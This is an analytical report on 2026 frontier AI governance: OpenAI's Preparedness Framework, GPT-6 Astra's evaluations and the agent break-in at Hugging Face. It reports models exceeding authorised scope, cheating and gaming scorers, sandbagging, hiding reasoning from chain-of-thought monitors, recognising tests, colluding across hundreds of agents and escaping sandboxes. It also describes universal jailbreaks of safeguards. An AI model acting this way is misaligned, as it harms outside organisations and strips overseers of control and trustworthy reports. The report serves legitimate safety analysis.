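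If every new model passes a test's indicative threshold with a near-perfect score, the test can no longer help distinguish a High model from a Critical one. Developers replace tests that have become too easy, but a new test makes comparisons with older models harder.

### What a model does without being told

AISI also tests how models behave when nobody has asked them to do harm. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, it gave the model a simulated security exercise and checked whether it stayed within the permitted targets. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches victims by tampering with software they rely on. The exercise involved no real systems, and the model's cyber classifiers were off.

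GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

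Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement in itself, but a developer that saw only the requests might conclude that Astra was more careful than the older models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra overstepped limits less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in two of the company's own tests. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut outside the assigned task. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. In the other, the models met a barrier during office work, such as a message denying access. Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

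Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's tests and worse in AISI's. Ability may explain part of the difference, because AISI's figures count completed attacks and so would leave out a weaker model's failed attempts. Astra may also have learned to respect the kinds of boundary that OpenAI tested without learning a general rule about staying within its task. OpenAI accepts that its result of zero does not show that Astra would respect every limit in the real world, since the test used only two planted services in an unusual kind of exercise.

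A model's conduct is harder to test than its ability, because a single genuine success shows that it can do something, while good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. OpenAI and AISI both drew on earlier incidents to design their tests, but AISI regards finding failures that no previous model has shown as an urgent, unsolved problem.

### Models that recognise a test

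AISI considers the main limitation of its Astra results to be simulation awareness, the possibility that the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and changed its behaviour. A model might behave better because it expects someone to grade it, or attack more freely because it has worked out that the victims aren't real.

Realistic tests are hard to build. AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox on its own research platform and took precautions to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

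Researchers can look for signs of awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model. It calls this "oversight gaming" if the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. These measures depend on the model writing down what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra controlled its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

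Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is especially damaging to capability tests. OpenAI pushed Astra to do badly on evaluations without its monitors noticing, and the model succeeded. This shows that Astra can hide its ability when told to, but not that it has ever done so unprompted. If a model sandbagged during a real evaluation, its score would still be a lower bound on its ability, but could be too low to be useful. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. One possible check is to train the model briefly on correct answers. If its score jumped by more than so little training could normally produce, that would suggest it already had the ability.

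### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can get too high a score on a test by cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks shortly before its release to estimate the length of task it can complete. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software.

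The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

If task length doubles every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 18 months of progress. A developer could hardly use such a result to decide when to start building safeguards.

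None of the three ways to score attempts in which the model cheated is satisfactory. Counting them as failures ignores the possibility that the model could have solved the task honestly. Excluding them removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes credits the model with software work it never did, although finding a flaw in the test is itself a hacking skill, and a real attacker wouldn't care whether the model had followed the rules. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and agents in one of its exercises took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

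METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. That conclusion may well be right, but METR had to use the trend to interpret its test, even though developers rely on tests to correct forecasts based on such trends.

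GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI caught and reported it. METR took some reassurance from this, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Astra makes this concern more pressing because it misbehaved less than Sol in OpenAI's tests but is also harder to monitor. The improvement may be real, but tests that rely on reading the model's reasoning can't fully confirm it.

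### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers increasingly apply safeguards to a model without claiming that it has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "treating" GPT-5.6 "as High" in cybersecurity and biology, but states outright that the models do not reach High in AI self-improvement. A month later, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

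This cautious wording became common as models improved. When the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking exercises, developers had good evidence that the models couldn't carry out a whole attack. Once a model passes most of the quick tests, a developer needs a more realistic study to rule out the danger, and such studies are slow and often inconclusive.

With about 75 people in each group, the laboratory trial could not exclude a doubling of the novices' success rate. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group, all working in a laboratory for weeks, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The trial didn't show much benefit from AI, but it also didn't rule out a benefit large enough to matter, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's decision that summer to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

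A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability therefore means that it lacks enough evidence to place the model below a threshold. This doesn't establish that the model has the ability, or even that it probably does. A developer could use the same words whether it thought the chance was 5% or 90%. The wording also depends on how much testing the developer has done, because a few tests can rule out very little. The statement would be more informative if the developer also said which tests it had run, how close the scores were to the indicative thresholds and how likely it thought the model was to have the ability.

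The approach is sound as a rule for action because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a model is safe, so uncertainty leads to more protection. Legitimate users bear the drawbacks of the added protection.

Treating a model as High without confirming that it is may also weaken the incentive to keep testing, because the company gains little from an expensive study to settle the question. But the company still needs to know how far the model is from Critical, and that gap can close quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and by September it had one that it judged to be Critical.

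## How are safeguards put in place before they are needed?

A developer that can no longer rule out a dangerous ability needs defences that are ready, or nearly ready, when the test results arrive. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI starts by listing the plausible ways a planned release could lead to severe harm. It then names safeguards against each one, decides how to measure each safeguard and what result is good enough, and judges the risk that remains.

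Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen. Part of its plan might look like this:

| Route to harm | Safeguard | Measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The novice asks the model for help | Refusal training | Share of harmful requests refused when experts try to trick the model | A trick nobody has tried |
| The novice spreads the work over many innocent-looking questions | Monitoring of accounts | Time taken to catch staff who play the attacker | Someone who uses several accounts |
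| The novice poses as a scientist to get fewer restrictions | Checks on identity and employer | Share of fake applications rejected | A real scientist with bad intentions |
| A criminal group steals the weights | Encryption and limits on access | Results of break-in attempts by hired testers | An employee who already has access |

Going through the routes one by one makes gaps easier to see. In this plan, nothing protects against the employee, so the developer has to add another safeguard or explain why it accepts the risk.

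A poorly chosen measure can make a weak safeguard look strong. AI Lab Watch calls the Beta's plan to rerun capability evaluations after mitigation "totally inadequate", because safeguards mostly work when somebody asks a harmful question directly but fail against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. A developer therefore has to test its safeguards with people who are trying hard to beat them.

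### The main safeguards

Refusals are the most familiar defence. On a set of jailbreak tests in cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. Even the higher rate gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI also runs a stricter test, in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers over a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them.

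Monitoring can limit how many attempts an attacker gets, but it has to find very few malicious users among many innocent ones. Suppose 10 out of 10 million daily conversations are malicious, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It would flag 9 malicious conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones. Developers therefore run a fast filter on every conversation and pass whatever it flags to slower, more accurate checks.

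In the summer of 2026, OpenAI built a system to monitor its models during training and testing. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. A model could therefore continue for up to an hour after the system first detected a problem, which is a long time in an automated cyberattack. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

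Developers can also give different users different levels of access. A hospital's security team may need a model to write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and a general refusal would prevent this. The developer can verify the team's identity and lift the restriction only for that team. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to some users. Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk.

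None of these measures helps once somebody has copied the weights, so developers try to make copying slow and easy to detect. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in under half an hour. Capping outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second would stretch the theft to more than 18 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice it.

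### When layers fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose an attacker has to get past refusals, a filter on the model's answers and a monitor that reviews whole conversations, and each layer stops 90% of attempts. If the layers fail independently, the share of attempts that gets through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all fail on the same attempts, the second and third layers add nothing and 10% get through.

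Safeguard layers usually fail together on some attempts and independently on others. Suppose 2% of attempts use a trick that gets past all three layers, such as writing the request in a code that none of them can detect, and the layers fail independently on the rest.

| How the layers fail | Share that gets through | Successes in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 100 |
| Together on 2% of attempts, otherwise independently | about 2% | about 2,050 |
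| Always together | 10% | 10,000 |

In all three cases, a developer that tested each layer separately would find that each one stopped 90% of attempts. The developer can tell the cases apart only by running the same attacks against the whole system.

OpenAI tested Astra's monitors by telling the model to attack a planted target. A monitor that read only Astra's chain of thought caught every successful attack when Astra did not know about the monitor, but far fewer when it did, even though nobody had asked the model to hide anything. Some of the successful attacks contained no written reasoning. Adding a second chain-of-thought monitor would have helped little, but a monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack.

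Monitoring a model's actions isn't always enough to catch misbehavior. When Astra sandbagged on multiple-choice questions, the first stage of OpenAI's production monitoring missed almost all the deliberate mistakes, presumably because they look much like accidental ones.

### The Safeguards Report

Before releasing a model that has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's staff collect the evidence about its defences in a Safeguards Report. According to OpenAI, the report should include:

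- the ways severe harm could happen, each matched to its safeguards and security controls
- details of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the risk that remains
- any important limitations of the information.

The Safety Advisory Group reads this alongside the Capabilities Report. It also considers the threat model and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. For example, if a filter worked well in English but nobody had tested it in other languages, the group could ask for those tests or recommend an English-only release.

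OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards, because it can reuse those it built for earlier models. But when several models share a filter, a single jailbreak may work on all of them.

The process is weakest in its standard of proof. AI Lab Watch notes that version 2 lets OpenAI cite how often people jailbroke its earlier models as evidence that a new one is safe. That rate does little to show whether one skilled team could repeatedly jailbreak the new model, and one team may be enough to cause a pandemic. The evidence would be reasonable if a disaster required a hundred different groups to misuse the model, because a few successes would not matter.

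AI Lab Watch also finds the security standard hard to assess, because it is mostly general principles, such as giving staff only the access they need. AI Lab Watch would prefer OpenAI to publish the results of break-in tests, or at least to state which attacks competent testers had tried without success. That would let readers judge the defences without seeing the full report, though OpenAI would have to leave out details useful to an attacker.

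### Precautionary designation

A precautionary designation applies a threshold's safeguards to a model before anyone has shown that the model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer needs a six-month laboratory study to settle whether its new model helps novices make pathogens. Delaying the release would leave customers without the model for six months, while releasing it without extra protection would expose the public to the risk during that time. With a precautionary designation, the developer can release the model with safeguards now and relax them if the study shows they aren't needed.

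OpenAI treated Astra this way in biology. Astra scored above the warning level on three of OpenAI's four tests for the High threshold, but OpenAI suspected that two of those three had become too easy. It concluded that the model should "precautionarily" count as High and added that laboratory studies might change this. OpenAI also scored the tests cautiously, counting every refusal as a correct answer. On one test this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% warning level.

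The approach works only if the safeguards already exist. It is easier to apply at the High level than at the Critical level, where the response may include stopping development.

### Three early cases

Anthropic and OpenAI both used precautionary designations before Astra. In each of these three cases, the company said it lacked proof that its model had crossed the threshold.

| Model | Treated as | Main safeguards added |
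|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Needing ASL-3 protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Filters on questions and answers, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, more than 100 security controls |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High in biology and chemistry | Stronger refusal training, two-stage monitoring, suspension of suspicious accounts |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | High in cybersecurity | Automated monitoring, a trusted-access programme for security work, transfer of risky requests to a less capable model |

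Anthropic gave the fullest explanation of how it protected its model weights. Two people had to authorise access to them, and the company limited the rate at which data could leave its systems. These measures were meant to stop groups such as criminal gangs, but Anthropic did not claim they would stop the most capable national intelligence agencies. Anthropic's filters covered a narrow range of topics, initially focusing on biology, so that ordinary users would rarely notice them.

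Outsiders found ways around the safeguards in all three cases. A few months before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had invited the public to attack an earlier version of its filters. Four people passed every level of the challenge, and one of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different harmful requests. Soon after the release, a researcher at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reported that in about six hours he had obtained more than 15 pages of instructions for making a nerve agent. Because Anthropic had concentrated on biology, this is better evidence of gaps in what the filters covered than of how well they worked on biology.

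In tests of two OpenAI products, AISI found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent's biology safeguards, which OpenAI then worked to block. It also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber safeguards.

The safeguards may still have been useful despite these results, because AISI's testers are experts and the High threshold in biology concerns novices, most of whom could not find such a jailbreak themselves. But once an expert publishes a jailbreak, a novice can copy it. The developer therefore has to find and fix jailbreaks faster than they spread, which makes monitoring and rewards for reporting jailbreaks as important as the filters.

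The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also disputed which safeguards OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework's table of thresholds lists protection against misalignment for any large-scale internal deployment of a model that is High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not apply that protection to GPT-5.3-Codex, saying the model could not act alone for long periods. The Midas Project alleged that this broke the framework and therefore California law, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the protection was needed only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

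The wording is ambiguous. Long-range autonomy appears in the table's description of the risk but not in its list of safeguards. AI Lab Watch noticed the problem in April 2025, ten months before the release, so OpenAI had time to clarify the text. When a safety rule is unclear, following the stricter reading also fits a precautionary designation better.

### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, it also tightened the controls on its most capable models, with isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of weights. It also began monitoring Astra wherever the model acted as an agent, including during training. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements, but other Astra work continued.

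On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed two further pauses in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. One was a two-week pause for its latest models intended for release. The company later said this pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and gave it time to harden its training systems. The other pause, to its largest planned reinforcement learning run, was still in effect. Meanwhile, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests to study how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

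OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

OpenAI guarded against malicious users with refusals, filters and investigations of suspicious accounts. It had been improving much of this protection since it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, so the precautionary designation that month gave it nearly seven months of practice before it needed to protect a Critical model. OpenAI also relied on training to prevent harmful actions by Astra itself, along with a version of its internal monitoring that could stop suspicious activity automatically.

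OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) notes that OpenAI at first restricted access to selected organisations. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released model could do defensive security tasks such as reviewing code, but that OpenAI blocked advanced security uses such as writing exploits. OpenAI opened the advanced uses to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak programme.

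According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might be able to review a flagged action and continue, but if software connected directly to the model was running the task, the task would stop.

The protection against misuse seems stronger than the protection against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledged that Astra-class models could evade monitors of their chain of thought "under adversarial conditions". OpenAI regards alignment as the main defence and monitoring as an extra layer. As evidence of alignment, it cites a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as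 GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is good evidence about common faults but not about rare ones. If a model did something catastrophic in one task out of a million, 54,000 tasks would have only about a 5% chance of including even one case. In a related objection to version 2, AI Lab Watch argued in 2025 that a model disposed to subvert its safeguards could misbehave so rarely that testers never saw it. Nothing suggests that Astra does this, but the simulation could not rule it out.

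### Did OpenAI follow version 2?

Version 2 required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before it had such a model.

OpenAI did not update its framework first, since it still linked to the April 2025 version when it designated Astra as Critical. At the end of September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Version 2 had stated an expectation, not a promise. But updating first was meant to settle the rules before OpenAI had a Critical model it wanted to release, and that did not happen.

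It is harder to say whether OpenAI met the halt requirement. OpenAI has not described any point at which it stopped all development of Astra. Some training and testing continued throughout August, and the largest run resumed before the formal designation. OpenAI also does not describe any of its pauses as the halt required by version 2.

OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to the word "until". The framework requires a halt only until the safeguards are specified, and OpenAI listed new controls in the same announcement as its warning about Astra. On this reading, the halt could have been very short, and OpenAI complied by pausing only the work that did not meet the controls. It could add that Astra was not officially Critical until 1 September, when the controls were already in place.

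On a stricter reading, a list of controls does not count as a standard. Version 2 describes what safeguards should achieve at the High level but not at the Critical level. On 18 August, OpenAI was still defining some of its security requirements and gathering evidence about alignment. If it had no complete Critical standard by then, the framework called for a full halt as soon as Astra reached the threshold. Waiting for the formal designation also makes little sense as a precaution, because the model was just as capable in August as it was when OpenAI finished assessing it.

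The stricter reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the wording is too loose to show that OpenAI clearly broke the rule. It requires a company to "specify" safeguards, which can be done in a day, and outsiders can't check those safeguards against an unpublished standard. In effect, OpenAI partially paused under new controls, then judged for itself that the controls were good enough.

A reasonable argument for a partial pause is that a complete halt would also stop much of the safety research, because developers need to run a model to find out whether their monitors and sandboxes can contain it. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects to the more secure systems. But the need for safety research justifies small experiments under strict controls better than it justifies restarting the largest run before the new framework was ready.

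OpenAI presented the pauses as evidence that it was willing to slow down. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, says in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not resume their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. The company also said it needed a broader approach than the existing framework, covering training as well as release. That is a good reason to rewrite the framework, but it doesn't explain why the release couldn't wait for the new version.

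When version 2 appeared, AI Lab Watch noted that OpenAI "hasn't yet figured out" how to respond to Critical capabilities. The company then had almost 16 months before it issued its warning about Astra. California is more critical of OpenAI's priorities in a lawsuit filed in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cites 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, as signs of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". The delays to Astra are some evidence against that charge, since OpenAI gave up research time to improve its security. But it did so after the break-in and the first signs of a Critical model, although version 2 was meant to have the standard ready beforehand.

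## What if a model causes harm before it is released?

A model can do harm as soon as its developer lets it act on real computers, which happens long before release. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks by running code and using tools. Testers then give it more tasks, and staff may use it in their own work before release. At any of these stages, it may have access to the internet, the company's code or other important systems.

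Fewer people can misuse an unreleased model, but misaligned behaviour doesn't depend on outside users. An unreleased model may also be less restrained than a released one. ChatGPT runs behind filters, monitors and standing instructions, but testers remove many such protections from an unreleased model during elicitation, when they try to find out what it can do. The developer still knows little about the model at that stage, so testers depend heavily on the sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs.

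OpenAI encountered a mild form of this problem when its staff began using a model trained for long-running tasks. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company built new tests from those failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI found that improving a model's results on the new tests also made it behave more safely in use.

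OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its investigators established that other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in grew out of cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI was running as preparedness work, to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they would need at release. In the main evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. Some of the 898 tasks may have no solution.

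Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI never planned to release it. The company intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
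| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out the shared service, and security staff open an incident |
| 8 July | With the service rebuilt and tests running again, agents regain contact with each other and with the internet |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
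| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI's investigators to the agents and then to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' conduct during six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

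The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Others broke into an application on Modal, a cloud platform, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

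This harm was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators agrees in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and adds that it might be the last. That could happen if later models become better at hiding such behaviour.

### Why the agents attacked

Greenblatt writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents had developed a cheat for the whole ExploitGym evaluation within four hours, and OpenAI says most of them already had the correct flag. This casts doubt on the early explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in late July, that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass.

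Some agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check both that a flag was correct and that they had found it by attacking the intended flaw. They therefore spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't check for the intended flaw, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

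The models broke into a company while trying to pass a test, and OpenAI says they had no malicious intent. If that is right, a developer that watches only for hostile goals could miss this kind of attack.

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. Training probably strengthened the cheating. Attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more common during a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, and the run rewarded some of these attempts.

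The impossible tasks also mattered. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task appears broken, which should help whether or not a sandbox contains them.

The agents behaved differently from one another. One recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused, but carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A developer that had watched only a handful of agents might easily have seen only cautious ones.

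If each of 1,200 agents, working alone, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to break into an outside system, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will try. If the agents can communicate, others may then join in. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. A hundredfold reduction in each agent's chance would cut the 70% to about 1%.

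OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), though the web version of the investigators' report gives 26 June as the starting date. Either way, the investigation left out the warnings in May and the days when OpenAI finally noticed the agents, so the account of how the company responded comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

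### Incidents elsewhere

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

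The two companies' incidents therefore had different immediate causes. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents found flaws that nobody knew about. Anthropic had set up its tests incorrectly, so more careful configuration would have helped it more than OpenAI. In both cases, though, models given hacking exercises reached real organisations.

ITPro describes a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face incident, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. These disclosures show that the problem extended beyond one sandbox, but not how common such incidents are, because companies can disclose only the ones they have found.

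### What OpenAI had foreseen

OpenAI had foreseen much of this. Fifteen months before the break-in, it warned in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework that a model skilled at hacking might get past a sandbox. It also warned that a model at the Critical level might attack OpenAI's own infrastructure, as well as military and industrial systems.

OpenAI also suggested defences such as limiting a model's internet access and credentials, having another AI model supervise its actions, and keeping records that nobody could edit. It proposed "canary evaluations", which test whether a model can get past a weaker version of the company's security controls. It said a model's attempt to escape its container would count as evidence against the claim that the model reliably follows instructions.

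In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI said it might assess risks such as loss of control at any point in a model's life, including during development.

The largest omission was cooperation between agents. Version 2 discusses a misaligned model that causes harm by itself and a model that colludes with the AI systems overseeing it, but not hundreds of agents on separate tasks pooling what they have learned. A test that finds one agent unable to break out provides little evidence about what a thousand could do together.

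Version 2 was also unclear about whether its rules applied to tests. The misalignment rule that The Midas Project had invoked over GPT-5.3-Codex covers large-scale internal deployment of models that are High in cybersecurity. Internal Model 1 was very probably High, since it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High. Running about 1,200 agents is also large-scale by any ordinary standard. But OpenAI could argue that an evaluation isn't a deployment. The rule was meant to contain capable models inside the company, so it should have covered these tests.

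Before the incident, OpenAI was monitoring the chain of thought in many frontier training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, which it says it had considered the highest-risk kinds of work. It did not run these monitors on the evaluations that led to the break-in.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, so the system available in July might have missed more. Still, it could have caught something if it had been switched on.

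OpenAI's clearest failure to follow a written rule was in how it responded to warnings. It had said it would require continuous security monitoring for High models, with on-call staff ready to respond rapidly around the clock. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders handling the outage in July did not know about the message board or its significance. They fixed the security flaws they had found and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs like these.

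Safety drills might have exposed this weakness earlier. In a drill, one team could have reported that an agent had got onto the internet, and managers could have timed how long the report took to reach somebody with the power to stop the tests. In version 2, OpenAI had given drills a lower priority in favour of continuously attacking and assessing its safeguards. Those tests find flaws in a sandbox, but they don't necessarily show whether people will pass on a warning.

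Overall, OpenAI fell short more in taking precautions than in foreseeing the risks. It had not foreseen that so many agents would cooperate, but it had foreseen the escape and already had tools that could have detected it. It had judged the tests less dangerous than other work and protected them less.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

After the break-in, OpenAI quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1 and began the summer's pauses in training. It also required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools.

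On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. In response, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models offline, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

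OpenAI handled this incident better than the one in July. One of its new monitors caught the September model, whereas in the earlier case about eight weeks passed between the first observations and the discovery of the attack. The better monitoring reduced the damage, but the model still got past its containment, which OpenAI had begun strengthening two months earlier to prevent this kind of failure.

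OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central system for stopping its research models. The software that runs a model needs permission from Control Room before producing each answer. If Control Room fails, frontier research models can't produce answers until it is working again. A model stops within 35 seconds of a decision to stop its task, much faster than the hour that OpenAI's August alert procedure allowed. That figure excludes the time taken to reach the decision. A monitor can trigger a stop automatically, but if people have to judge a doubtful alert first, their review will take most of the time.

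OpenAI also shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. In version 2, a model's abilities determine which safeguards it needs, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. The decision suggests that OpenAI had begun to treat a model's tendency to exceed its authorised scope as a reason to withhold it, even without a published threshold for that tendency.

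A developer that pauses loses ground to competitors that continue. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards across the industry.

Anthropic had made narrower changes in August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, but the Greek site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said the delay was independent of any safety incidents.

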